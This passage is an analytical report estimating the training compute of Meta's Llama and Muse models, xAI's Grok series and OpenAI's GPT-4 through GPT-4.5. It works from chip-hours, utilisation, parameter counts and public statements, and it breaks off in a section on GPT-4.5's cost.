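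Training Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million H100-hours, or 1.11 × 10^11 chip-seconds. The run used 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, so each chip averaged 341 × 10^12 FLOP/s, 35% of its 16-bit peak.

| Model | H100-hours | Average speed per chip (10^12 FLOP/s) | Share of 16-bit peak | Share of 8-bit peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 30.84 million | 341 | 35% | not applicable |
| Llama 4 Scout | 5.0 million | 227 | 23% | 11% |
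| Llama 4 Maverick | 2.38 million | 262 | 26% | 13% |
| Llama 4 Behemoth | not published | 390 (Meta's figure) | 39% | 20% |

Meta reported a utilisation of about 40% for the main phase of the Llama 3.1 405B run, on 16,384 chips. The 35% estimate is lower partly because its formula, six operations per parameter per token, leaves out the attention arithmetic. NVIDIA counts 2.17 × 10^16 operations for training this model on one sequence, which is 9% more than the formula gives for 8,192 tokens. Including the extra operations raises the estimate to 38%. Hardware failures and less efficient later stages of training could easily account for the rest of the gap. If Meta used all 16,384 chips throughout, the run lasted about 78 days.

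The check works only if the hours and the operations are for the same model. Meta's 39.3 million H100-hours for Llama 3.1 cover three models, so dividing the largest model's operations by that total gives a utilisation of 27%, which is too low and could be mistaken for poor engineering.

Scout and Maverick have low utilisation even by the 16-bit measure. One likely reason is that chips training a mixture-of-experts model have to send each token to the chips that hold the right experts, and they sit idle while the data travels. The operation count for Scout is also somewhat too low, because Meta trained it on passages of up to 256,000 tokens, and attention takes far more arithmetic on long passages than on short ones.

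Meta directly reported Behemoth's training speed as 390 × 10^12 FLOP/s per chip in FP8, on 32,000 chips. It described this as high utilisation, although it is only a fifth of the H100's 8-bit peak. Llama 3.1 405B had reached about the same speed per chip in 16-bit, so FP8 brought Behemoth no visible gain in speed, even though it doubles the theoretical peak. At the reported speed, 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP would take 48 days and about 37 million chip-hours, five times as many chip-hours as Scout and Maverick used together.

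These results show that estimating a closed model's training compute from GPU-hours can give a figure that is much too high. If Meta had published only Scout's 5.0 million H100-hours, an analyst who applied the usual 30–50% utilisation to the 16-bit peak would have estimated 5.3 × 10^24 to 8.9 × 10^24 FLOP, up to about twice the operation count. An analyst who assumed 8-bit training would have estimated 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP and placed Scout above the European Union's 10^25 threshold, when it was well below.

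Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report*, part of the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, gave Meta zero for disclosing the compute of its final training run because the company had reported chip-hours rather than FLOP. Meta also scored zero on the run's duration and on the number of chips. Readers can calculate pretraining compute from the chip-hours, but the index requires compute across all stages of training. Meta's hours cover only pretraining, so nobody outside the company can calculate how much compute its reinforcement learning used.

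### Less compute, similar scores

By the usual count, Llama 3.1 405B used 9 times as much compute as Scout and 17 times as much as Maverick, but the newer models match or beat it on many of the tests in Meta's model card. GPQA Diamond and MATH are the science and mathematics tests described earlier, and LiveCodeBench tests programming.

| | Llama 3.1 405B | Scout | Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute (FLOP) | 3.8 × 10^25 | 4.1 × 10^24 | 2.2 × 10^24 |
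| MMLU, pretrained model | 85.2% | 79.6% | 85.5% |
| MATH, pretrained model | 53.5% | 50.3% | 61.2% |
| GPQA Diamond, after post-training | 49.0% | 57.2% | 69.8% |
| LiveCodeBench, after post-training | 27.7% | 32.8% | 43.4% |

Most of the saving in arithmetic comes from the mixture-of-experts design, which Meta used for the first time in Llama 4. Llama 3.1 405B is a dense model, so every token passes through all 405 billion parameters. Maverick alternates dense layers with layers that contain 128 "routed" experts and one shared expert. Each token goes to the shared expert and one routed expert, so it uses only 17 billion of the model's 400 billion parameters. Training Maverick therefore takes 24 times less arithmetic per token than training Llama 3.1 405B. Maverick trained on 1.4 times as many tokens, so its full training run took 17 times less arithmetic.

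Training a dense model of Maverick's total size on the same text would have taken 5.3 × 10^25 FLOP. That model would probably have been better than Maverick, since inactive parameters add less to a model's ability than active ones. Inactive parameters still seem to help, because Scout has as many active parameters as Maverick and used nearly twice the compute, but Maverick has almost four times as many parameters in total and scores higher on every test in the table.

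Distillation from Behemoth is another possible reason for Maverick's lead. In ordinary pretraining, a model learns from the token that actually came next, called the hard target. A distilled model also learns from soft targets, the probabilities a teacher model assigns to every possible next token, which carry more information per word of text. Meta trained Maverick on both, with a loss function that changed the balance between them during training, and reported substantial improvements in quality. Meta also credits Behemoth with improving Scout, but describes the procedure only for Maverick. Without a version of Maverick trained with no teacher, there is no way to tell how much of the gain came from distillation and how much from better data or more experts.

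A forward pass through Behemoth takes 2 × 288 billion operations per token, so producing soft targets separately for Maverick's 22 trillion tokens would have taken 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, more than five times Maverick's own training compute. Meta avoided most of this through what it calls codistillation, training Maverick on predictions that Behemoth made on much of the same text during its own pretraining. Meta ran extra forward passes only for new data in Maverick's training.

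Scout, Maverick and their teacher model, Behemoth, together took about 5.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train, compared with about 4.5 × 10^25 for the three sizes of Llama 3.1. Meta's total training compute for a generation of models therefore rose by roughly 30%, even though the compute used for its largest released model fell by a factor of 17.

### What became of Behemoth

Meta never released Behemoth. It announced the model in April 2025, while Behemoth was still training, and published benchmark results in which it beat GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in mathematics and science. According to Glenn Lockwood's reference page *Llama 4*, Meta abandoned the model because it performed poorly. In August 2026, Meta's download page, *Llama 4*, offered only Scout and Maverick.

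Meta probably still spent most of the compute. In its April 2025 announcement, it described Behemoth's post-training, which included large-scale reinforcement learning and removing 95% of the fine-tuning data to keep only the best examples. Developers normally begin post-training when pretraining is finished or nearly finished. However, Meta has not published a final token count, so Epoch AI's figure of 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP is still based on an unfinished run.

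Behemoth was also a modest step up in compute for a company with Meta's hardware. In the forum discussion *Meta releases Llama-4 herd of models*, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that it used about 30% more compute than Llama 3.1 405B and only twice as many chips, though he thought Meta should have had more than 100,000 chips available for it by then. At 4–5x a year, compute would have grown about threefold in nine months.

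### Other models with published inputs

Few other developers have published enough to calculate a large model's training compute. Where they have, the totals are mostly closer to Llama 4's than to Llama 3.1 405B's. Epoch AI has figures for several of these models, and the totals for Qwen3-8B and MAI-Thinking-1 come from the calculations in the previous section.

| Model | Developer | Year | Training compute (FLOP) |
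|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | DeepSeek | 2024 | 1.0 × 10^24 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | Alibaba | 2024 | 7.9 × 10^24 |
| Nemotron-4 340B | Nvidia | 2024 | 1.8 × 10^25 |
| Pangu Ultra | Huawei | 2025 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| Qwen3-8B | Alibaba | 2025 | 1.7 × 10^24 |
| MAI-Thinking-1 (base model) | Microsoft | 2026 | 6.3 × 10^24 |

Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, took more than twice as much compute to train as any model in this table. Model size alone is a poor guide to training compute. Qwen3-8B has fewer than half as many parameters as Maverick uses for each token, but Alibaba trained it on more tokens, so it took about three-quarters as much compute as Maverick.

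Training runs kept growing after mid-2024, but well-documented models don't show this because most of the developers with the largest runs stopped publishing details. Epoch AI's estimate of the training compute for xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, is 12 times the figure for Llama 3.1 405B.

### Meta's 2026 models

Meta has since joined the developers that disclose less. Its new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, replaced Llama with a model family called Muse. The first Muse model, Muse Spark, came out in April 2026 without downloadable weights. According to the article *Life After Llama*, Meta withheld details including the model's parameter count, architecture, training data and training methods. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) includes graphs of performance against reinforcement learning compute, but it measures that compute in training steps. Converting steps into FLOP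 would require knowing the number and length of the model's attempts in each step.

Meta presents Muse Spark as the bottom of a "scaling ladder", which Fortune (2026) describes as a plan in which each generation has to validate the approach before the company trains a larger one. The next step came in October 2026, when Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) introduced two models built on larger base models than Muse Spark's and trained at Prometheus, a data centre with a capacity of about a gigawatt. Meta did not give the models' size, token counts, training time or share of Prometheus used, so their training compute cannot be estimated from the site's capacity.

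Three days later Meta released weights again. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) gives 816 billion total parameters and 42 billion active ones, but no token count or chip-hours, so estimating the model's training compute requires assuming a token count. With 22 to 40 trillion tokens, the range Meta used for the released Llama 4 models, pretraining would take between 5.5 × 10^24 and 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP. Matching the compute of Llama 3.1 405B would require 150 trillion tokens, nearly four times Scout's total. Reinforcement learning would add to the pretraining compute, and the addition could be substantial because Meta built the model for long coding tasks.

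Muse Glimmer, a smaller open-weight model, is even harder to compare with other training runs. According to Meta's *Muse Glimmer Model Card* (2026), it has 30 billion parameters and Meta distilled it from Muse Spark, so even a complete record of its own training would leave out the compute used to train Muse Spark.

### Llama as a yardstick for closed models

Epoch AI's estimates for other companies' models also depend on the Llama figures, because it uses them to infer compute from benchmark scores. On its mid-2025 list, Llama 3.1 405B is the largest released model with an estimate based on published parameters and tokens, so it sets the upper end of the curve that relates scores to compute. Closed models with similar scores get similar compute estimates, such as 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4o and 3.6 × 10^25 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

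A method for estimating training compute from benchmark scores can quickly go out of date. Maverick's pretrained version scores 85.5% on MMLU, against 85.2% for Llama 3.1 405B. An analyst who had only these scores would conclude that the two models took about the same compute, overestimating Maverick's by a factor of 17. The largest error in Epoch AI's test of the method was a factor of 4.6. Maverick came from the same company only nine months after Llama 3.1 405B, and the error could be larger for a closed developer with better techniques or a stronger teacher model.

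The gap has probably widened since. Meta rebuilt its architecture, optimisation method and data selection for Muse Spark. To compare the new recipe with the old, it trained a series of small models and fitted a scaling law, a curve that predicts performance from compute. It concluded that the new recipe could reach Llama 4 Maverick's capabilities with less than a tenth of the compute. If that holds at full scale, training a model as good as Maverick would now take under 2.2 × 10^23 FLOP, less than OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020.

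In that claim, Meta compared the compute each recipe needs to reach the same performance. Muse Spark is a much stronger model than Maverick, so its own training run may well have been larger. The comparison also relies on extrapolation from small models, and outsiders cannot repeat it because Meta did not publish the underlying FLOP figures.

Greater efficiency makes compute estimates based on benchmark scores too high, but post-training can make them too low. Meta compared Muse Wonder Full with the smaller Muse Spark 1.3 by plotting each model's scores on the kinds of task targeted in post-training against its scores on untargeted tasks. Muse Wonder Full did better on the untargeted tasks than the smaller model's trend would predict from its scores on the targeted ones. Meta attributes the difference to the larger base model. Developers often target the skills that popular benchmarks test,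 so two models can have nearly equal scores on those benchmarks even when one had a much larger pretraining run, and an estimate based on those scores would miss the extra compute.

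## Grok 3 and Grok 4 on xAI's Colossus cluster

The two largest training runs with public estimates are Grok 3 and Grok 4, both by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 3, released in February 2025, took 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP to train, and that Grok 4, released that July, took about 5 × 10^26. Grok 3 was the first model in Epoch AI's data above 10^26 FLOP, according to *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), and in 2026 Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known run. xAI has published no total for either model, so outsiders estimate the totals from the size of one cluster and a few remarks by Musk and his staff. Another reading of those remarks puts Grok 4's training compute about a quarter lower.

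### The cluster

xAI built Colossus in a former Electrolux appliance factory in Memphis, Tennessee. Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025), writing for SemiAnalysis, say construction took 122 days. The cluster came online in September 2024 with 100,000 H100s, six times as many chips as Meta had used for Llama 3.1 405B. To get enough power quickly, xAI brought in temporary generators and used Tesla batteries to absorb surges. Its engineers then had to track down mismatched firmware, faulty cables and the occasional transistor flipped by a cosmic ray, as R&D World recounts. According to Fortune (2024), the city's utility expected the site to draw up to 150 megawatts.

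xAI then doubled the cluster, though accounts differ on when. In its February 2025 announcement of Grok 3, the company was already writing about "our 200,000 GPU cluster", while SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the number passed 200,000 in May. By September 2025, Ontiveros and colleagues counted roughly 200,000 H100s and H200s (an H200 is an H100 with more memory) and about 30,000 of Nvidia's newer GB200s, drawing around 300 megawatts in all.

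The exact date of the expansion has little effect on the compute estimates, because Grok 3's pretraining ran on the original 100,000 or so chips and Grok 4's reinforcement learning ran on the larger cluster.

### What xAI said about the two runs

xAI has described its training runs almost entirely as multiples of other runs. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 2, the 2024 model, took 3.0 × 10^25 FLOP, which makes it possible to convert some of these multiples into totals.

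| Statement | Who made it | Implied total (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 3's pretraining used 10x Grok 2's compute | Musk, before the release | 3.0 × 10^26 |
| Grok 3 used 10–15x Grok 2's compute | xAI researchers, February 2025 | 3.0–4.5 × 10^26 |
| Grok 4 had 100x Grok 2's training | Musk, July 2025 | 3.0 × 10^27 |

The first statement comes from a post on X quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk confirms that Grok 3 is coming soon*, and the second from a livestream covered by SiliconANGLE (2025). Both may be true, since Musk was describing pretraining alone and the researchers may have included later stages. xAI's *Grok 3 Beta* (2025) gives another comparison, "10x the compute of previous state-of-the-art models", without naming the models. If they were comparable to GPT-4o, which Epoch AI puts at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, Grok 3's total would be 3.8 × 10^26 FLOP.

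The hundredfold claim cannot be right as a count of operations. *xAI releases Grok 4, claiming Ph.D.-level smarts across all fields* (Buntz, 2025) reports that Musk reached it by counting one tenfold increase from Grok 2 to Grok 3 and another from Grok 3 to Grok 4. At 40% of their 16-bit peak, 200,000 H100s would need about 440 days to perform 3 × 10^27 operations, but xAI released Grok 4 only 140 days after announcing Grok 3. Even with 8-bit arithmetic at 35% utilisation, the run would take 250 days.

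The second tenfold increase probably applied only to reinforcement learning. xAI said it used ten times as much compute on RL for Grok 4 as for Grok 3. Palazzolo, in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*, singled out this figure as a sign of the industry's shift towards post-training. Multiplying a tenfold increase in pretraining by a tenfold increase in RL gives 100, but that isn't the growth in any actual quantity of compute.

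*Grok 4* (2025), xAI's most detailed account, reports that the company used the 200,000-GPU cluster to run RL "at pretraining scale", with over an order of magnitude more compute than before. It also reports that new infrastructure and algorithms had made training six times more compute-efficient. It is unclear whether the "order of magnitude" includes this efficiency gain. If it does, the number of operations might have risen as little as twofold.

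The phrase "pretraining scale" is also ambiguous, and much of the disagreement over Grok 4's total compute comes from it. It could mean that the RL stage used as many operations as pretraining, or that it occupied the chips for as many hours. The second reading implies much less compute, because RL runs at much lower utilisation.

### Epoch AI's estimate

Epoch AI estimated Grok 3's training compute from the length of the run, the available hardware and public statements by xAI and Musk. The estimate is 15.3 times its figure for Grok 2, at the top of the range that xAI's researchers gave.

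For Grok 4, Epoch AI started from what was known about Grok 3's training and made assumptions about how much xAI had scaled it up. This gave 246 million H100-hours, from which it calculated the electricity:

246 million hours × 0.7 kW × 2.03 × 1.2 × 0.75 ≈ 315 GWh

The 0.7 kW is the H100's maximum power draw. The factor of 2.03 accounts for the other hardware in the cluster, such as network switches, and the factor of 1.2 accounts for cooling and losses in power conversion. The last factor is included because clusters draw about three-quarters of their peak power during training. Epoch AI gives the total as 310 GWh.

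It estimated the cost in two ways. Renting H100s at $1.90 to $2.20 an hour would have cost about $490 million. Spreading the purchase price of the chips over their useful life and adding electricity at 8 to 20 cents per kilowatt-hour gave the same figure. Both methods use the 246 million hours, so their agreement is evidence for the hourly price but not for the number of hours.

The power figures are at least plausible for the site. They work out to 1.28 kW per H100, or 128 megawatts for the original 100,000 chips and 256 megawatts for 200,000. These totals are somewhat below the 150 and 300 megawatts reported for the cluster's two stages.

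Dividing the 5 × 10^26 FLOP by the chip time gives the average speed of each chip:

5 × 10^26 FLOP ÷ (246 million × 3,600 seconds) = 5.6 × 10^14 FLOP/s

That is 57% of the H100's 16-bit peak, or 29% of its 8-bit peak. The 16-bit figure is too high to be credible, because utilisation is usually 30–50%, Meta reported about 40% for Llama 3.1 405B, and a run with a large RL stage should average less than ordinary pretraining. Utilisation of 29% would be unremarkable for 8-bit training, so Epoch AI's two numbers are consistent only if xAI did most of the training in FP8, which it may well have done. In 16-bit at 40% utilisation, the same hours would give 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP.

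Epoch AI warns that xAI's statements are often vague and that there is significant uncertainty in both the hours and the FLOP.

### Nesov's lower estimate

Vladimir Nesov, the forum commentator who analysed Llama 4's compute, gets a lower total from the same public record. He starts with Grok 3's pretraining, which he assumes took 100,000 H100s three months at 40% utilisation, with the 16-bit peak rounded to 10^15 FLOP/s:

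100,000 chips × 7.8 million seconds × 10^15 FLOP/s × 40% = 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP

Nesov estimates that Grok 3's pretraining used about 3 × 10^26 FLOP. The three months of training and 40% utilization are his own assumptions, but the result matches Musk's statement that pretraining used ten times Grok 2's compute. Nesov considers that statement weak evidence for 16-bit training, since FP8 would have roughly doubled the total to 6 × 10^26 FLOP, or twenty times Grok 2's compute.

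One estimate of Grok 4's pretraining compute relies on the opening slide of xAI's launch livestream, which showed the same amount for Grok 4 as for Grok 3. xAI also charges the same API prices for the two models, so Grok 4 may be Grok 3's base model with much more RL. Musk later said that both models have a base of 3 trillion parameters, which is consistent with this.

Nesov reads "pretraining scale" as equal chip time, so he adds another three months on 100,000 H100s for RL, but at lower utilisation. In one comment he assumes that RL's utilisation is three to four times lower than pretraining's, which gives about 9 × 10^25 FLOP. In another he takes the ratio from xAI's prices of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. A model processes input tokens in parallel, much as in pretraining, but generates output tokens one after another, as in RL. If prices follow the cost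 of chip time, the same amount of arithmetic takes about five times as long for output, which gives about 6 × 10^25 FLOP.

API prices are only a rough guide to utilisation, because they also reflect profit margins and competition, and several developers charge the same 1:5 ratio. Memory limits are a better reason to expect slow RL on Colossus. At one byte per parameter, a model with 3 trillion parameters needs 3 terabytes, while a server with eight H200s has 1.1 terabytes of memory. xAI therefore had to spread each copy of the model over several servers, and generation slows down when servers have to exchange data for every token. GB200 systems link 72 chips with about 13 terabytes of memory in total, but Nesov doubts that xAI had enough of them for long enough to do most of Grok 4's RL.

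His estimate may still be too low, because RL also includes training on the generated tokens. Generating a token takes 2 FLOP per active parameter, and training on it takes another 6. If generation ran at 8% utilisation and training at 40%, generation would take 2 ÷ 0.08 = 25 units of time and training 6 ÷ 0.40 = 15, so average utilisation would be 8 ÷ 40 = 20%. If xAI trained on only a quarter of the generated tokens, the average would be 12%, close to Nesov's first assumption.

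The table applies these assumptions to three months of RL on 100,000 H100s, added to 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP of pretraining.

| Assumption about RL | Average utilisation | RL compute (FLOP) | Grok 4 total (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five times slower than pretraining | 8% | 6 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^26 |
| 3.5 times slower than pretraining | 11% | 9 × 10^25 | 4.0 × 10^26 |
| Slow generation, with training on every token | 20% | 1.6 × 10^26 | 4.7 × 10^26 |
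| As many operations as pretraining | 40% | 3.1 × 10^26 | 6.2 × 10^26 |

The last row takes "pretraining scale" literally as a count of operations, a reading that neither Nesov nor Epoch AI adopts. Epoch AI's totals for Grok 3 and Grok 4 are only about 4 × 10^25 FLOP apart, so if the two models share a base, its figures allow for even less RL compute than Nesov's do. The two Grok 4 estimates differ mainly because they start from different figures for Grok 3's pretraining.

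### Which hours fit

Nesov's account implies far more chip time than Epoch AI's, even though its FLOP total is lower. Three months on 100,000 chips is 216 million H100-hours, and an equal amount of RL brings the total to 432 million. At Epoch AI's rates for power and rental, that would use about 550 GWh and cost about $860 million. A run this long was possible on the expanded cluster, which could have completed the RL half in 45 days.

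Epoch AI's figure of 246 million hours is hard to reconcile with an RL stage at pretraining scale. If pretraining took 216 million hours, only 30 million remain for RL, about six days on 200,000 chips. An equal split would give pretraining 123 million hours, or 51 days on the original cluster. Fitting 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP into that time would have required 52% of the FP8 peak, but Patel and Nishball put achievable FP8 utilisation at 35% for a cluster of this size.

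At least one of three things therefore seems to be true: the hours are too low, the FLOP figure for Grok 3 is too high, or xAI overstated its RL stage. Nesov's version avoids the conflict by assuming the length of the pretraining run, which xAI has not published.

The disagreement matters little when comparing Grok 4 with other models. The totals of 3.7 × 10^26 and 5 × 10^26 FLOP differ by much less than a factor of three, the margin Epoch AI's database allows for even a "confident" estimate. Under either total, Grok 4 used roughly ten times as much training compute as Llama 3.1 405B. The cost of the run is more uncertain than the FLOP total suggests, because it depends directly on the disputed hours.

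### Results against models with less compute

When xAI launched Grok 3, it published benchmark scores for the model with reasoning turned off, alongside scores for several rivals. The table combines some of these scores with Epoch AI's compute estimates. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of the MMLU exam, SimpleQA tests recall of short facts, and MMMU uses questions that include images.

| | Grok 3 | Grok 3 mini | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
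|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute (FLOP) | 4.6 × 10^26 | not published | 3.8 × 10^25 | 3.6 × 10^25 |
| GPQA | 75.4% | 66.2% | 53.6% | 65.0% |
| LiveCodeBench | 57.0% | 41.5% | 32.3% | 40.2% |
| MMLU-Pro | 79.9% | 78.9% | 72.6% | 78.0% |
| SimpleQA | 43.6% | 21.7% | 38.2% | 28.4% |
| MMMU | 73.2% | 69.4% | 69.1% | 70.4% |

Grok 3 had the highest score of the four on every test and was trained with about twelve times the estimated compute of GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Its lead over Claude was large in science and programming but only two or three points on MMLU-Pro and MMMU. The rivals were older models, so some of the gap probably came from better data and methods. Epoch AI inferred both rivals' compute from benchmark scores, so the twelvefold ratio is an unreliable basis for judging how much the extra compute helped.

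The comparison with Grok 3 mini is more informative, because the same company trained both models at about the same time. Grok 3 mini came within one point of Grok 3 on MMLU-Pro but got only half as many SimpleQA questions right. A larger model trained with more compute can store more facts, and xAI recommended the mini version for technical tasks that need less world knowledge.

Reasoning training then produced gains about as large as Grok 3's lead over its rivals. The reasoning version of Grok 3 scored 84.6% on GPQA and 79.4% on LiveCodeBench, 9 and 22 points above the ordinary version. Part of this improvement came from using more computation on each answer.

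Grok 4 set several records when it came out. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles designed to resist memorisation, it scored 15.9%, against about 8.6% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. In Vending-Bench, a simulation in which a model runs a vending-machine business, it averaged a final net worth of $4,694, compared with $2,077 for Claude Opus 4 and $844 for human players. xAI reported these results itself and chose which benchmarks to present. Epoch AI estimates that Claude Opus 4 was trained with 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, with a likely range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26, so Grok 4 probably used between 2.5 and 10 times as much compute.

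Grok 4's scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 expert-written questions, suggest how much a model's performance depends on how it is used after training. Scientific American's *New Grok 4 Takes on 'Humanity's Last Exam'* reports that Grok 4 scored 25.4% on its own, 38.6% with tools such as web search and code execution, and 44.4% in its "Heavy" version, which runs several agents on the same problem. The article also mentions criticism of Grok 4's programming and of how easily users could get around its safeguards.

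xAI's record compute did not give it a lasting or general lead. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) notes that most state-of-the-art models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, used less than three times GPT-4's compute, or under about 6 × 10^25 FLOP. Grok 4 used at least six times that amount on either estimate.

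### Smaller models in 2026

xAI's next flagships had smaller base models. The company, which took the name SpaceXAI in July 2026 after SpaceX acquired it, has continued to disclose parameter counts through Musk's posts and public remarks. The counts are totals, and he has not given the number of active parameters.

| Model | Total parameters | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | 3 trillion | released February 2025 |
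| Grok 4 | 3 trillion | released July 2025 |
| Grok 4.5 | 1.5 trillion | released July 2026 |
| Grok 4.6 | 2 trillion | released August 2026 |
| Grok 4.8 | 2.5 trillion | in beta testing |
| Grok 5 | 6 trillion announced | not released |

Grok 4's parameter count is not entirely settled. *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior*, published soon after the model's release, lists 1.7 trillion parameters but notes that xAI had not disclosed the architecture. *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports a later figure from Musk. His figure is more direct evidence, because he was comparing Grok 5 with its predecessors.

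Grok 4.5 is built on V9, a base model that xAI finished pretraining in May 2026 and then trained further on data from the coding tool Cursor. V9 was three times the size of the 0.5-trillion-parameter model then handling Grok's traffic on X, according to IANS's *Grok 4.5 enters private testing at SpaceX, Tesla* (2026). Grok 4.5 was therefore larger than the model it replaced for most users, though it had half as many parameters as Grok 4. PYMNTS's *SpaceX Readies Expansion of Grok AI Model* (2026) gave 9 July as Grok 4.5's public release date.

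Grok 4.6 followed on 12 August. Musk had said in July that it would beat the 1.5-trillion-parameter model in every respect and run at nearly the same speed, according to 凤凰网's *马斯克：Grok 4.6训练进入最后阶段，2万亿参数模型下周完成初步训练* (2026). xAI trained it for longer than Grok 4.5, partly on AI-generated data meant to improve its reasoning. It scored 61 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines nine benchmarks, putting it level with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and one point behind Claude Fable 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026).

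The parameter counts are not enough for a useful estimate of training compute. If xAI's models resemble Llama 4, with 4–16% of their parameters active and 22–40 trillion training tokens, pretraining would take between 8 × 10^24 and 6 × 10^25 FLOP for Grok 4.5, and between 1.1 × 10^25 and 8 × 10^25 for Grok 4.6. But the same assumptions give at most 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP for Grok 3, well below either hardware-based estimate. With 16% of its parameters active, Grok 3 would have needed about 100 trillion tokens to reach even 3 × 10^26 FLOP. xAI evidently used more text, more active parameters or both.

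Scaling down from Grok 3 instead gives much higher estimates. If the newer models activate the same share of their parameters as Grok 3 and were trained on the same amount of text, Grok 4.5's pretraining would take half of Grok 3's compute, or 1.5–2.3 × 10^26 FLOP, and Grok 4.6's would take two-thirds, or 2.0–3.1 × 10^26 FLOP. Estimates for Grok 4.5's pretraining therefore range from 8 × 10^24 to 2.3 × 10^26 FLOP, a factor of nearly 30. Both methods put the newer models' pretraining compute below Grok 3's, but a long enough RL stage could make up the difference, and xAI has published nothing about that stage's length.

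### The wait for Grok 5

xAI had not released Grok 5 by early December 2026. Musk announced it in November 2025 as a 6-trillion-parameter model, with a release planned for the first quarter of 2026. In April 2026 he said that the company was training seven models at once on Colossus 2, its second Memphis site, which Epoch AI rates at 1.5 million H100 equivalents and which also supplies computing power to Anthropic. One of the seven had 6 trillion parameters and another had 10 trillion. He did not say which would become Grok 5.

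Engineering problems have slowed the smaller models as well. xAI delayed Grok 4.7 in September because RL had penalised long answers too heavily, and the model had learned to give up on hard tasks too early. In the same week, Musk said that Grok 4.8 would finish initial training within days and move on to RL, according to 凤凰网's *马斯克：Grok 4.8模型本周完成训练，参数量2.5万亿* (2026). On 10 November he announced that it had entered RL. EconoTimes' *Musk Says Grok 4.8 Enters Reinforcement Learning Before Limited Rollout* (2026) reports that he partly blamed the delay on a rewrite of xAI's RL and inference software in C and C++. He also conceded that Grok 4.8 was weaker than Claude Opus 5.5, but said Grok 5 should be able to beat Opus 5.5 in perhaps two or three months.

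If the 6-trillion-parameter model has the same share of active parameters as Grok 3 and trains on the same amount of text, its pretraining would take 6–9 × 10^26 FLOP, making it the largest known run. The 10-trillion-parameter model would take 1.0–1.5 × 10^27 FLOP under the same assumptions. Developers usually train larger models on more text, and if xAI increased the text in proportion to model size, the totals would be 1.2–1.8 × 10^27 and 3.3–5.1 × 10^27 FLOP, respectively. xAI has not announced Grok 5's final parameter count, active parameter count or training compute.

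## OpenAI from GPT-4 through GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 and GPT-6

OpenAI's GPT-4 was the largest known training run at its release in March 2023. GPT-4.5 probably took several times as much compute as GPT-4, but GPT-5 very likely took less than GPT-4.5. OpenAI published GPT-3's training compute, while the figures for the later models are Epoch AI's estimates.

| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Basis |
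|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10^23 | OpenAI's own count |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | reported chips and length of run |
| GPT-4 Turbo | November 2023 | 2.2 × 10^25 | benchmark scores |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | benchmark scores |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 6.4 × 10^25 (disputed) | benchmark scores |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | about 5 × 10^25 | assumed base model plus RL |

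On these figures, training compute rose 1.8-fold from GPT-4 to GPT-4o, but this increase is uncertain because it is smaller than the average error of Epoch AI's benchmark method, a factor of 2.2. An error of that size could put GPT-4o's training compute as low as 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP, which is less than GPT-4's, or as high as 8.4 × 10^25 FLOP.

### A hundredfold for each whole number

According to Epoch AI, OpenAI increased training compute around 100-fold with each whole-number generation of GPT before GPT-5. The increase from GPT-3 to GPT-4 was somewhat smaller, about 67-fold on the figures above. By the same pattern, a half-step such as GPT-4.5 would be a tenfold increase, since two tenfold increases multiply to 100.

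Extrapolating this way from GPT-4 gives 2.1 × 10^26 FLOP for GPT-4.5 and 2.1 × 10^27 for GPT-5. A training run of the latter size was hardly feasible in 2025. Even 200,000 H100s, the size of xAI's expanded Colossus cluster, would have needed about 307 days at 40% utilisation, longer than the practical limit of about nine months.

A hundredfold increase in training compute takes 2.9 to 3.3 years at 4–5x a year, so a GPT-5 of that size would have been due between January and July 2026. Commercial pressure kept OpenAI from waiting that long. Many people had expected a model called GPT-5 as early as November 2023, and Epoch AI thinks GPT-4.5 was probably an attempt to build one.

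### Two figures for GPT-4.5

Epoch AI has given two very different indications of GPT-4.5's size. Its mid-2025 list of large models gives GPT-4.5 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, three times GPT-4's total. But in its September 2025 article on GPT-5, Epoch AI expected GPT-4.5's training cost to be slightly below Grok 4's $500 million. A worked example in the same article uses around $200 million for GPT-4.5's pretraining.

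Both sums can be converted to FLOP using a rental price of about $2 per H100-hour, the figure in Epoch AI's costing of Grok 4. At that price, $200 million pays for 100 million chip-hours, and $450 million, if that is what "slightly lower" than $500 million means, pays for 225 million. Assumed utilisation in the table is 40% for 16-bit training and 35% for 8-bit. The last row comes from the forum discussion *How to Update If Pre-Training is Dead*, where one participant supposed that OpenAI had trained GPT-4.5 on 100,000 H100s for three months, at 40% utilisation in either format.

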